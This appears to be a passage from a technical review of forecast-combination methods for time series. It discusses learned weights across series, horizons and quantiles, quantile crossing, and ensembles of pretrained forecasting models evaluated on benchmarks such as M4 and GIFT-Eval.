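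The combination system that Ankile and Krange built, called DONUT, had a lower overall OWA on M4 than FFORMA, 0.830 against 0.838. One of its networks is an autoencoder, which compresses each series into 32 numbers and learns by trying to rebuild the series from them. A second network reads these numbers along with FFORMA's features, the frequency and the type of data, and outputs weights for 14 methods. (Their text gives a MASE of 1.636 and their table 1.544. Only the second fits the OWA.)

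Ankile and Krange report that the improvement is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.006. They credit both the learned features and the larger pool, but they changed these and the meta-learner at the same time. They measured each feature's importance by shuffling it across series. Four of the five most important features were learned ones, but shuffling any single feature raised OWA by only about 0.004. The network also used some of the new methods. On average, it gave more weight to a method that pulls forecasts back towards the mean than to the naive method, but it gave almost none to a straight-line regression or to the regression for the 1st percentile.

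DONUT would have come second in M4, behind ES-RNN, which scored 0.821. ES-RNN did better than Felici and Sudoso's full network on yearly data (0.778 against 0.794) and monthly data (0.836 against 0.846), but worse on quarterly data (0.847 against 0.833). Adding ES-RNN to the pool is therefore a more promising way to improve the forecasts than building a better network to weight the nine older methods.

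Kang and colleagues point out that researchers using M4 after 2018 have another advantage over the entrants, because they can see the test values and can experiment and tune their methods in ways the entrants could not. They therefore don't claim that their method would have beaten FFORMA in the competition. The same caution applies to every lead of about 0.01 on this dataset.

The traffic data are the main case where a network did clearly better than trees. Even the plain network improved on FFORMA by 12.6% on hourly traffic, although the inconsistent scores make the exact size doubtful. The traffic series all have the same length, so the network doesn't need to pad them with zeros. They also measure the same kind of thing, so filters that learn the shape of a day's traffic on one sensor will probably be useful on thousands of others. M4 mixes finance, industry and population series of very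 different lengths, so a convolutional network has fewer shared patterns to learn.

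## How far should the weights vary across series, horizons and quantiles?

Most of the systems so far give each base forecaster one weight per series, which applies to the whole horizon. The weights could instead be the same for all series, or also vary by month ahead. If the forecasters predict quantiles, each quantile can have its own weights. More variation lets a combination use each forecaster where it does best, but leaves less data for estimating each weight.

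### Counting the weights

Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, write the most flexible version as

$$\hat{y}^{(n)}_{h,q}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}w^{(n)}_{i,h,q}\,\hat{y}^{(n)}_{i,h,q},$$

where $n$ is the series, $h$ the step of the horizon and $q$ the quantile level, which marks a position in the range of possible outcomes. Dropping an index from $w$ means using the same weights along that dimension.

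Suppose nine forecasters predict 1,000 monthly series 18 months ahead at nine quantile levels. One held-out window then supplies 18,000 outcomes.

| Weights differ between | Number of weights | Outcomes for estimating each set of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters only | 9 | 18,000 |
| Forecasters and quantile levels | 81 | 18,000 |
| Forecasters and steps | 162 | 1,000 |
| Forecasters and series | 9,000 | 18 |
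| All of these | 1,458,000 | 1 |

Under Elliott and Liao's $(M-1)/T$ rule, estimating nine weights adds about 0.8% to the squared error with 1,000 outcomes and 44% with 18. The actual increase is larger because outcomes from the same months are not independent.

Separate weights for each series therefore require many parameters, unless a meta-learner supplies them. Letting a meta-learner's weights also vary by step adds few parameters. The last layer of Ma and Fildes's network uses 1,161 parameters to turn 128 numbers into nine scores. Producing nine scores for each of the seven weeks would take 8,127, still a small share of the network's parameters.

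### Separate weights for each step

Some methods get worse faster than others as the horizon grows. *Horizon-specific Expert Fusion for Photovoltaic Power Forecasting* (2026) combined eight forecasts of a solar power station's output. At 15 minutes ahead, LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, got 62% of the weight and N-HiTS, a neural network, got 31%. At 240 minutes, LightGBM got 74% and TimeMixer, another neural network, got 17%.

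Fitted weights would differ between forecast steps even if the best weights were the same, because each set has its own estimation error. *Reducing Multi-Horizon Photovoltaic Forecast Error through Tree-Anchored Expert Combination* (2026) tests whether the differences improve the forecasts. Using separate weights for each of 16 steps added 105 coefficients. This raised the error score by 0.00024 when the weights were fitted to minimize squared error, and lowered it by 0.00008 when they were fitted to minimize absolute error. The reduction is uncertain, because its interval included zero under two of three ways of resampling the data.

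In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) combined forecasts one to four weeks ahead for American states. They found no strong and consistent gain from using separate weights for each horizon or for each quantile level.

*Ensemble Complexity in Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) recommends shrinking local weights towards global ones as a compromise when data are limited. This is the same idea as shrinking weights towards equality, but with a different target.

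### Quantile forecasts and quantile loss

A forecast of the 0.9 quantile is a number that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. A shop might stock that amount so that it runs out in only one month in ten. The 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles form an 80% prediction interval.

The quantile loss, also called pinball loss, scores such a forecast. For level $q$ it is

$$\psi_q=\begin{cases}q\,(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if } y\ge\hat{y},\\ (1-q)\,(\hat{y}-y) & \text{if } y<\hat{y}.\end{cases}$$

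If the outcome is 112, a 0.9-quantile forecast of 130 has a pinball loss of 0.1 × 18 = 1.8. A forecast of 105 is closer, but its loss is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 because outcomes should rarely exceed this quantile. Raising a forecast slightly adds 0.1 per unit to the loss when the outcome is below the forecast and subtracts 0.9 per unit when it is above. These changes balance on average when the outcome is below the forecast 90% of the time, so the true quantile has the lowest expected loss. At level 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error.

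Wang and colleagues point out that weights for extreme quantiles are especially hard to estimate. On average, only two of 20 past outcomes lie above the true 0.9 quantile.

### When quantiles cross

Quantile forecasts cross when a higher quantile gets a lower value, such as a 0.9 quantile below the median. This can't happen if the weights are convex and the same at every quantile level, and each base forecaster's own quantiles are in order. The gap between the combined 0.9 quantile and the combined median is then a weighted sum of the forecasters' own gaps, and neither the gaps nor the weights are negative.

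With separate weights for each level, that argument fails. Suppose A forecasts a median of 120 and a 0.9 quantile of 125, while B forecasts 100 and 110:

| | A | B | Weight on A | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 120 | 100 | 0.9 | 118 |
| 0.9 quantile | 125 | 110 | 0.1 | 111.5 |

Each set of weights is convex, but the combined 0.9 quantile is 6.5 below the combined median. With convex weights, such a crossing is possible only if one forecaster's median exceeds another's 0.9 quantile. Neighbouring levels, such as 0.5 and 0.6, cross much more easily because their values are close together. *Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts* (2018) shows that fitting separate weights splits into an independent problem for each level, and nothing in those problems keeps the combined quantiles in order.

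The simplest remedy is to sort the values. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues prove in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) that sorting never increases the total quantile loss, whatever the outcome. In the example, swapping the two values lowers the total loss by (0.9 − 0.5) × 6.5 = 2.6. They also penalized crossings during training, which gave small further improvements.

Using the same weights at every quantile level prevents the combination from taking the median from one model and the 0.9 quantile from another. This is a drawback if, for example, model A has a good median but intervals that are too narrow, while model B has a poor median but realistic intervals. Fakoor and colleagues point out that if every base forecast is a normal distribution, combining the quantiles with shared weights always gives another normal distribution, even when the real outcomes are skewed.

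### Evidence for and against flexible weights

Fakoor and colleagues compared three weighting schemes of increasing flexibility, using six base models and 99 quantile levels. The simplest has six weights, one per model. The next has 594, one for each pair of model and level. In the last, each combined quantile can draw on all 99 quantiles of every model, which takes 58,806 weights. They fitted each version once with fixed weights and once with a neural network that took the predictors as input and produced the weights through softmax.

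On 34 datasets, more flexible weights generally did better, and the most flexible network did best on average. The advantage was largest where the predictors explained most of the variation in the outcome. These datasets were ordinary prediction tables whose rows were split at random into training and test sets, so both sets followed the same distribution. Forecasts, by contrast, are always tested on later dates, when conditions may have changed.

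Bosch and colleagues compared ways to combine 11 base forecasters on 50 time series datasets, fitting weights separately for each dataset on five held-out windows. Among 18 linear combinations, the best for quantile forecasts had one softmax weight per forecaster and quantile level, shared across all series and steps. The same design was best for point forecasts, where it has just one weight per forecaster because a point forecast involves only one level.

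The table gives errors relative to the median of the base forecasts, so a value below 1 means an improvement.

| Combination | Quantile forecasts | Point forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from past accuracy | 0.963 | 0.989 |
| Best linear combination | 0.947 | 0.975 |
| Best nonlinear combination | 1.011 | 1.033 |
| One combiner chosen on the last held-out window | 0.973 | 0.967 |
| Weighted average of 14 combiners | 0.945 | 0.954 |

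The nonlinear combination used boosted trees that output a forecast directly, and it did worse than the median. The results slightly overstate how well the linear group did, because Bosch and colleagues picked its representative from 18 candidates by test performance.

The method in the last row combines several degrees of flexibility. Its 14 combiners include some with separate weights per series, per step or per quantile level, and a second round of fitting determines how much each combiner counts. For quantile forecasts, the median training time was 721 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for the linear combination.

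### What theory says about choosing a combiner

*Theoretical Guarantees of Learning Ensembling Strategies with Applications to Time Series Forecasting* (Hasson, Maddix and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about choosing one combiner on held-out data, as in the fourth row of the table. The theorem covers several combiners that each learn from data how to combine the same base models. Researchers fit the base models on one part of the data and the combiners on another, then keep the combiner with the smallest loss on a validation set.

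According to the theorem, for any $\delta > 0$, the expected loss of the chosen combiner on new data is at most $(1+2\delta)$ times that of the best candidate, plus an extra term. This term is larger for smaller $\delta$ and shrinks as the validation set grows. It increases slowly with the number of candidates, less than doubling when they go from 10 to 100. The theorem covers learned weights, whereas a 2007 result covered only combiners with fixed weights.

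The theorem requires independent examples from one distribution, and extreme losses must be rare. The set of combiners can be infinite if a finite list of bounded numbers describes each one and small changes in those numbers have only a limited effect on the loss.

The guarantee is relative, so if every candidate is bad, the chosen one will be too. Counting the base models as candidates extends the guarantee to them.

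Hasson and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't apply directly to time series. To fit series into its framework, they have to treat the whole collection up to a given date as a single example, so the validation set contains only one example, which isn't independent of the earlier data. They describe the theory as only "directional" for forecasting. Bosch and colleagues found that choosing a combiner on the last window did worse than the best linear combination for quantile forecasts and slightly better for point forecasts.

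### Learning how much the weights should vary

Hasson and colleagues used the theorem as motivation for a family of combiners. Each member gives every forecaster a weight for each series, step and quantile level, with softmax making the weights convex. Fitting minimizes

$$\text{quantile loss}+\alpha_1 P_{\text{series}}+\alpha_2 P_{\text{steps}}+\alpha_3 P_{\text{levels}}+\alpha_4\sum|w|.$$

The three $P$ terms are entropy penalties. Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread, and each penalty is smallest when the weights are equal along its dimension. If every $\alpha$ is zero, all the weights are independent. If $\alpha_1$ is very large, all series have the same weights for a given step and level.

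The procedure uses three consecutive windows. For each setting of the $\alpha$s, it fits the weights on the first window and measures their loss on the second. It then refits the weights on the second window, using the setting with the lowest loss, and forecasts the third.

As printed in the appendix, the formula's series penalty evens out the weights across steps and levels within a series, which does not match the description in the text. The formula's last term is constant for convex weights because their sum is fixed, so it can only matter if it applies to the scores.

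This family's weights belong to particular series, so it isn't a meta-learner and has no weights for a series that wasn't in the fitting window. On the electricity data, which have 321 series, 24 steps, three quantile levels and six forecasters, it has 138,672 weights for 7,704 outcomes.

The next table gives the quantile loss on all five datasets, averaged over the levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Data | Series | Steps | Mean | Median | Best single method on validation data | Independent weights | Penalized weights |
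|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 321 | 24 hours | 0.062 | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Kaggle | 500 | 90 days | 0.156 | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.166 |
| M4 daily | 4,227 | 14 days | 0.043 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Road traffic | 862 | 24 hours | 0.146 | 0.123 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Wikipedia visits | 9,535 | 7 days | 0.387 | 0.349 | 0.334 | 0.337 | 0.319 |

On four datasets, the penalized weights beat the median by 9% to 24%. They also beat independent weights on all but the electricity data. For Wikipedia visits, Hasson and colleagues left exponential smoothing out of the pool because its errors were too large, which probably helped the mean more than it helped the learned weights.

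On the Kaggle data, the method's loss of 0.166 was 26% higher than the median's and 38% higher than that of the single method chosen on validation data. The plain mean also did better. Hasson and colleagues write that their method significantly improves on simple averaging, but they don't discuss this exception.

Having too many weights is only part of the explanation. Another baseline chose, from all 63 subsets of the six forecasters, the one whose plain average did best on the validation window. On the Kaggle data, its test loss was 0.160, against 0.120 for the best single method. Choosing among 63 options with 45,000 outcomes shouldn't cause much estimation error, so the forecasters' relative performance probably changed between the validation and test windows.

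The length of the horizon may have made it worse. On the other four datasets, the horizon is a whole number of days or weeks, so a given step falls at the same hour or on the same weekday in every window. The 90-day horizon here is 12 weeks and six days, so weights fitted to a Sunday are used for a Saturday.

### Noise that stays the same and conditions that change

Hasson and colleagues also tested whether their method can find out where each forecaster is unreliable. They added random noise to the base forecasts. In one experiment, the noise grew with the step, at a different rate for each forecaster. In the others, its size varied between series or between quantile levels. These are the losses on two of the datasets:

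| Size of noise varies by | Electricity: median | Electricity: penalized weights | Kaggle: median | Kaggle: penalized weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise added | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.132 | 0.166 |
| Step | 0.521 | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.197 |
| Series | 0.153 | 0.051 | 0.135 | 0.156 |
| Quantile level | 0.244 | 0.054 | 0.139 | 0.164 |

On the electricity data, the noise made the median up to nine times worse and barely affected the learned weights. Independent weights did almost as well as penalized ones, so these results support flexible weights more than they support the penalties. On the Kaggle data, the learned weights did worse than the median in two of the three experiments.

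The size of the noise was the same in every window, so a forecaster that was unreliable for a particular series during fitting was just as unreliable for it during the test. The experiments therefore show that flexible weights can exploit lasting differences between forecasters, but not what happens when a forecaster becomes better or worse after training.

To combine COVID-19 forecasts, Ray and colleagues picked the ten forecasters with the best record over the previous 12 weeks. They set the weights by applying a softmax to the forecasters' negative relative errors, and re-estimated the temperature every week. From May 2021 to March 2022, this method did better than equal weights for deaths and worse for cases.

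For deaths, a few forecasters were consistently good, and the weighted combination beat the unweighted median in nearly every week. For cases, the best forecaster kept changing. In July 2021, only Karlen-pypm predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. It then predicted continued growth as the wave began to fade, and within a few weeks it had the worst score of all the forecasters. The combination increased Karlen-pypm's weight just as its forecasts went wrong. The same thing happened with another forecaster during the Omicron wave in January 2022.

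This scheme estimated only one number from the data, so its failure can't be due to too much flexibility. Weights based on the past 12 weeks will always adjust late when the best forecaster changes within a month. A meta-learner that uses the current state of a series could in principle adjust sooner, but only if it was trained on earlier waves that show which forecasters do badly near a peak.

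## Do learned weights help when the pool holds deep or pretrained models?

Learned weights beat the simple average by the most when the pool contained bad forecasters, such as methods that ignore the daily cycle in hourly traffic data. Pools of modern networks contain fewer bad forecasters, so the average is harder to beat. The networks also tend to make the same mistakes. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models*, note that pretrained forecasting models have largely converged on the transformer, the architecture used in large language models.

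A short calculation shows how much similar errors matter. If $M$ models are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the squared error of their average, relative to that of one model, is

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}.$$

If four models have equal error variance and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the error variance of their simple average is 0.925 times that of a single model. For normally distributed errors with mean zero, the expected absolute error then falls by 3.8%, and even an unlimited number of such models would lower it by only 5.1%. Learned weights can do better than this only if they reflect which model suits which series.

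Running the pool also takes more compute. Nine statistical methods run on an ordinary processor, but pretrained models can have hundreds of millions or billions of parameters. Selecting one model avoids most of this computation if the choice doesn't require forecasts from all of them.

### Thirteen networks and one linear layer

TimeFuse, the system in *Breaking Silos*, combines 13 deep networks, each trained separately on the dataset it forecasts. It computes the weights from 24 features of the series, six each for the distribution of the values, their behaviour over time, their frequency spectrum, and the relations between the dataset's variables. A single linear layer turns the features into 13 scores, and softmax turns the scores into weights.

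The layer has only 24 × 13 = 312 parameters, not counting any constants, compared with about 99,000 in one channel of Ma and Fildes's network. This makes it easy to inspect. For example, the parameter that links stationarity to the Non-stationary Transformer is strongly negative, so this network gets more weight on series whose behaviour drifts over time.

The base networks learn from each dataset's training period, and the linear layer learns from their forecasts on a later validation period. Its loss is the Huber loss of the combined forecast. For an error $e$ and a threshold $c$, this is

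$$L(e)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 e^2 & \text{if } |e|\le c,\\ c\,(|e|-\tfrac12 c) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 1, an error of 10 adds 9.5 to the loss instead of 50, so a few wild forecasts can't dominate the training. The procedure trains one layer on all the datasets for each forecast length. To keep large datasets from dominating, it repeats examples from the smaller ones and alternates between datasets.

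The table shows mean squared errors, averaged over forecasts of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. The ETT datasets record the oil temperature and load of electricity transformers in two Chinese counties, hourly (h) or every 15 minutes (m). TimeXer is the strongest single network overall.

| Dataset | TimeFuse | TimeXer | Best single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.430 | 0.444 | 0.439 |
| ETTh2 | 0.365 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
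| ETTm1 | 0.369 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| ETTm2 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Weather | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Electricity | 0.163 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Road traffic | 0.419 | 0.466 | 0.422 |

TimeFuse's error is 3.6% lower than TimeXer's on average. Much of that gain comes from road traffic data, where another network, iTransformer, is almost as good as TimeFuse. The average gain over the best single network on each dataset is about 2.1%, which is a harder comparison because nobody knows the best network before seeing the test results.

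Giving the networks a longer history achieves a similar gain. For forecasts of 96 steps, TimeFuse with 96 steps of history has an average error of 0.257, compared with 0.269 for TimeXer. PatchTST, another transformer in the pool, reaches 0.260 by itself with 512 steps of history. TimeFuse also improves with the longer history, to 0.245.

*Breaking Silos* also tests the mean and the median of the forecasts from the networks with the lowest validation error. TimeFuse did better than both on all seven datasets, however many networks were combined. The best number to combine ranged from two on road traffic to ten on ETTh1, so a fixed average needs tuning for each dataset, while a single TimeFuse layer can be used for all of them.

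### Unseen datasets and automated ensembles

TimeFuse was tested on unseen datasets by training its linear layer on all the datasets except one and applying it to that one. For 96-step forecasts, it had a lower squared error than the best single network on six of seven datasets, and the average reduction across all seven was 1.6%. When training included the target dataset, the average reduction was 2.4%. The exception was ETTm2, where TimeFuse had a squared error of 0.1721 on unseen data and the best single network had 0.1712. On the weather data, TimeFuse had a lower squared error but a slightly higher absolute error, 0.2048 compared with 0.2047.

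However, four of the seven datasets aren't entirely unseen when held out, because ETTh1 and ETTm1 record the same transformer at different frequencies, as do ETTh2 and ETTm2. The base networks had also trained on the target dataset, so only the weighting was learned without it.

The appendix compares TimeFuse with three other ways of combining the same networks. Portfolio selection averages a subset that did well on validation data. Forward selection adds networks one at a time to reduce the validation error. A third method weights networks by how well they did on datasets similar to the new one. Portfolio selection came closest to TimeFuse, whose error was 2.3% lower on the seven datasets above, 3.1% lower on four road traffic networks and 3.5% lower on five electricity markets.

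The comparison with AutoGluon, software that fits 24 models and combines them automatically, is harder to interpret. AutoGluon ran out of time on two datasets and had a squared error of 3.4 million on ETTm2, against 0.17 for TimeFuse. An error that large means some forecasts diverged, so it isn't evidence about weighting. On the electricity markets, where AutoGluon worked normally, TimeFuse's average error was 2.3% lower, but AutoGluon had the lower error on two of the five. Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained model adjusted to each market, also beat TimeFuse on two markets.

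These gains require a lot of computation. On ETTh1, the linear layer takes about 0.15 milliseconds for a batch of 32 forecasts, and TimeXer takes 2.4 milliseconds. Running all 13 networks takes 145 milliseconds, about 60 times as long as TimeXer alone.

### GIFT-Eval

Most tests of pretrained models now use GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with over 144,000 series from seven domains, including energy, sales and web traffic. It has 97 configurations, each a combination of dataset, frequency and forecast length. It scores forecasts with MASE and CRPS, which averages the quantile loss over the whole predicted distribution and is approximated here using nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

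The leaderboard summarizes the 97 results in two ways. One divides each MASE by that of the seasonal naive method and takes the geometric mean, so a score of 0.70 means errors 30% smaller than that method's. The other ranks all entries on each configuration and averages the ranks. Average ranks depend on which other systems are entered, and when many entries are nearly equal, a 1% improvement can move a system up many places.

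Ning, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRouter*, list the relative MASE of single models and of systems that choose between or combine them:

| Single model | Relative MASE | System using several models | Relative MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.6978 | TimeRouter | 0.6765 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.7050 | TSOrchestra | 0.6768 |
| PatchTST-FM | 0.7069 | MoiraiAgent | 0.6887 |
| TiRex | 0.7158 | ZooCast | 0.6920 |
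| Moirai 2 | 0.7281 | Synapse | 0.6986 |
| Sundial | 0.7502 | TimeCopilot | 0.7051 |

The best system beats the best single model by 3.1%, close to the 3.8% calculated at the start of this section. Synapse and TimeCopilot are no better than Chronos-2 alone.

Small gaps on this benchmark can be due to chance. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) compares its own pretrained model with three leading ones and gives 95% intervals for the ratio of their scores. Against Chronos-2, the MASE ratio is 1.013, with an interval from 0.987 to 1.041. All six intervals, for MASE and CRPS, include 1, so they don't show a clear difference between the paper's model and any of the other three. A combination that includes Chronos-2 shares many of Chronos-2's errors, so the combination's gain over Chronos-2 should be less uncertain than a gap between two unrelated models.

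Combinations currently lead the ranking. Thierry and Rochet (2026) downloaded all 129 complete entries on 14 September 2026 and added their own, *TW3Cast*. The top eight are all systems rather than single models. Seven are "agentic", the leaderboard's category for systems that use agents or language models to generate or select forecasts, and the other is TW3Cast, in third place. The best of the six single models in TW3Cast's pool, a version of Toto fine-tuned on the benchmark's training data, ranked 23rd.

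Four months earlier, in May 2026, that Toto model was second on the rank measures, behind a combination from the same developers, according to *Toto 2.0* (2026). The combination applies FFORMA to pretrained models, with a separate meta-learner for each of 20 groups of frequency and forecast length. It came first on every measure, tying for first on one, so weights learned by trees also work with pretrained models.

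New single models are also improving quickly. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), TimesFM 3.0 has errors about 3% lower than Chronos-2's on GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks, averaged over eight groups of series. This measure differs from the one in the table, but the gain is about as large as TimeRouter's and requires running only one model.

### Weights from recent performance

*Synapse* (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) sets the weights without any training. Its pool has six pretrained models: Sundial, Toto and four versions of Moirai. It measures each model's CRPS over a recent stretch of the series and weights the models in inverse proportion to that error.

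Synapse then draws random samples from each model's predicted distribution, in proportion to the weights, and calculates the combined quantiles from the pooled samples. The quantiles can't cross, since they come from a single set of numbers. This differs from averaging the models' quantiles. If model A predicts a narrow distribution around 100 and model B predicts a narrow one around 130, averaging their quantiles with equal weights gives a narrow distribution around 115, while sampling gives two clusters, near 100 and near 130.

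Synapse also changes the weights along the horizon. After forecasting one step, it treats the median of its own forecast as the true value, adds it to the recent stretch, drops the oldest observation and recalculates the weights. This shifts weight from outliers to models close to the combined forecast. Das and colleagues call this a "self-reinforcing feedback loop" and report that it does substantially better than fixed weights. But it adds no new information about the future, and if most of the pool is wrong in the same direction, it will shift weight away from the model that is right.

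To show how much a combination could gain, they also picked the best model in hindsight at every time step. The best model changed at about half of the steps in the transport and web data. As with Ankile and Krange's hindsight weights on M4, much of this may be luck, since the best of six equally good models with independent errors would change at 83% of steps.

In Ning and colleagues' table, Synapse is 4% better than Moirai 2 but no better than Chronos-2, which wasn't in Synapse's pool. STRIDE_w_Synapse, the leader in September, combines Synapse with a method that passes information from a small language model to a forecasting model.

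### Selecting a model for each series

TimeRouter uses four pretrained models: Chronos-2, FlowState, PatchTST-FM and Sundial. For each model, a separate XGBoost classifier estimates whether that model will be the most accurate on a given series. The classifiers have 305 inputs, including summary statistics, shortened copies of the series and the forecasts, and each model's error on the end of the history. They learned from about 155,000 examples in the benchmark's training data.

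TimeRouter uses the model with the highest score unless the top two scores are less than 0.12 apart or the forecasts are nearly the same. In those cases, it averages the four forecasts, weighting each in inverse proportion to its model's error on the end of the history.

Ning and colleagues also tested TimeRouter without this fallback, so that it always used one model. The score was 0.6778 instead of 0.6765, so selection alone achieves about 94% of the gain over Chronos-2. The fallback helped most on long horizons, by 0.009, and slightly hurt on short ones. The paper doesn't compare TimeRouter with averaging the four forecasts for every series, which would show how much the classifiers contribute.

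Replacing XGBoost with a small neural network gave a score of 0.6787, and replacing it with logistic regression, which is linear, gave 0.6836. The choice of models in the pool mattered more than the type of classifier, as in the supermarket study. Removing Chronos-2 raised the score to 0.6876, and removing any other model raised it to between 0.6807 and 0.6834.

TimeRouter's decision takes 9.9 milliseconds per series, compared with 473 for MoiraiAgent, which uses a language model to select a forecaster. Neither figure includes the time to produce the forecasts. TimeRouter saves no forecasting time by choosing only one model, because its classifiers need forecasts from all four, plus the models' errors on the last part of the history.

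### Choosing once per dataset

TW3Cast chooses the models for each of the 97 configurations in advance and stores the choices in a table. Sixteen configurations use a single fine-tuned model, and 54 use the average of two to four models. A forecast in these 70 configurations takes about 2.2 model runs on average. The other 27 use the winner of a tournament among existing pretrained models, or a blend when the result is close.

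The models in each blend always have equal weights. Thierry and Rochet cite the forecast combination puzzle as background for this choice and use the data only to choose which models to include. They test candidates on 100 to 600 windows from the end of each configuration's training data. A fine-tuned model is included only if it beats the tournament winner on those windows. If the tournament winner is less than 5% ahead, a blend of the pool's two largest types of model replaces it, because such a narrow win is usually noise.

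TW3Cast's average MASE rank was 19.4, compared with 33.8 for the best single model in its pool. Its rank on the quantile measure was 24.6, which put it eighth. Using the tournament for every configuration gave a rank of 38.0, worse than the best single model. On the 27 configurations where TW3Cast uses the tournament, the tournament's rank was 19.8 and the best single model's was 28.1.

On the other 70, the chosen models beat the tournament on 69, with a median gain of 2%. This consistency is surprising, because the gains are so small and the models were chosen using earlier data. The results also combine the effects of fine-tuning, averaging and selection, so they don't show how much averaging contributes.

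Kayaalp, Türkmen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting*, use the same approach to replace one large model with several small ones. They train a small version of Chronos-Bolt, with 1 to 9 million parameters, on all the training data for 200,000 steps. They then make specialists by training copies for 1,000 more steps on one type of data, such as hourly series or energy data. For a new dataset, they test every specialist on a validation window and either use the best one or combine several by greedy ensemble selection. This method repeatedly adds the model that most improves the combination, then weights each model by how often it was added.

 

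Their main benchmark, Chronos Benchmark II, contains only datasets that none of the models had trained on. Greedy selection from specialists for each frequency had a MASE about 8% to 9% lower than a single general model of the same size. Combining several general models that differed only in their random starting points gained about 3%. Kayaalp and colleagues attribute this to the small random differences between large-corpus models, which leave little error for averaging to cancel, whereas specialists correct systematic errors on their own kind of data. One selected specialist with 4 million parameters did about as well as general models with 200 to 500 million.

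Simple averaging did much worse than the usual procedure, raising the MASE relative to the seasonal naive method by 0.242. Weights based on each model's past accuracy raised it by 0.186. The pool again contains bad forecasters. For example, an average of all the specialists includes the yearly specialist's forecast of an hourly series.

### Weights from a language model

In *REATS*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to output the weights. Its prompt describes the series, including its trend and seasonality, in words and numbers. The prompt also describes each forecaster in the pool and gives the average of the best weights for the three most similar series in the training data. The model writes a short explanation and then a table of whole-number percentages that sum to 100.

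Training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates examples that pair explanations with the weights that turned out best. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards weights whose squared error is close to the lowest possible. If $\delta$ is the gap between the two errors, the main part of the reward is

$$r=\frac{1}{1+20\,\delta}.$$

The reward is 1 for a gap of 0, 0.5 for a gap of 0.05, and 0.09 for a gap of 0.5. A plain reward of $-\delta$ has no lower limit, so one very bad answer could hide the differences between the good ones.

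Zhang and colleagues tested REATS on eight datasets with two pools of four models. The models used 96 steps of history to forecast the next 96. The table gives the average squared error.

| Method | Pretrained models | Small trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.1753 | 0.2111 |
| Simple average | 0.1902 | 0.3173 |
| Best fixed weights | 0.1597 | 0.1352 |
| RLMC (neural network) | 0.1602 | 0.1771 |
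| REATS | 0.1384 | 0.1080 |

REATS did 13% better than the best fixed weights on the pretrained pool and 20% better on the small models. Most of the gain on the small models comes from the weather data, where the error was 0.021 for REATS and 0.207 for the fixed weights. On the other seven datasets, REATS's error was only 3.5% lower. The pool of small models was also poor. TimeXer, the strongest single network in *Breaking Silos*, had an error of 1.91 on ETTh1 here, about 12 times that of the others, which suggests that something went wrong in its training.

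The network-based alternative was RLMC, the reinforcement learning system described earlier. It tied with fixed weights on the pretrained pool and did 31% worse on the small models, so adapting the weights to each series doesn't always improve the forecast.

REATS can also weight models it didn't train on. After training on the small models, it had an error of 0.1442 when weighting four pretrained ones, compared with 0.1564 for the best fixed weights. However, its error on road traffic was 0.141, compared with 0.084 for the fixed weights.

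Its explanations are weaker evidence than they look, because the model learned to produce reasons that fit a set of weights. A program generated the training examples by starting from the best weights and finding plausible reasons for them. Generating the explanation and the weights takes about 1.1 seconds per series, on top of the time needed to run the four forecasters.

### Is weighting worth the cost of running several models?

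Xie and colleagues leave open how to make adaptive weights beat model selection consistently while limiting the computing resources needed for inference. They point out that studies don't report running time, memory and the number of active parameters consistently, so readers can't weigh the gains against the resources used.

Two of the studies above compare selection and weighting with the same pool. The table averages Kayaalp and colleagues' results over four model sizes.

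| Test | Selecting one model | Weighting | Gain from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency specialists, MASE | 0.900 | 0.890 | 1.1% |
| Frequency specialists, quantile loss | 0.906 | 0.903 | 0.4% |
| Domain specialists, MASE | 0.946 | 0.936 | 1.1% |
| Domain specialists, quantile loss | 0.944 | 0.935 | 0.9% |
| TimeRouter, GIFT-Eval | 0.6778 | 0.6765 | 0.2% |

The gains are small and not fully consistent. For frequency specialists, selecting one model gave a lower quantile loss than combining them at two of the four sizes. Kayaalp and colleagues conclude that the difference may not justify running several models. Cawood and van Zyl found a similar gain of 1.3% with their pool on M4. Neither study in the table used a neural network to set the weights, so a better weighting method might produce larger gains. REATS had a larger gain over fixed weights, but Zhang and colleagues don't compare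 it with selecting a model for each series.

Whether a 1% gain is worth the extra computing depends on how the selection works. Kayaalp and colleagues choose a model once per dataset, so every later forecast needs only one run, and weighting four models would take four times the computing. TimeRouter has to run all four models before it can choose, so averaging them needs no extra model runs, and even a 0.2% gain is worth taking.

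Whether the extra runs are worthwhile also depends on how often forecasts are needed. A retailer that forecasts once a week can easily do four runs per product. Some GIFT-Eval datasets come from monitoring business software every ten seconds, and there the extra runs would use computing power that could instead go to, for example, a larger model or a longer history.
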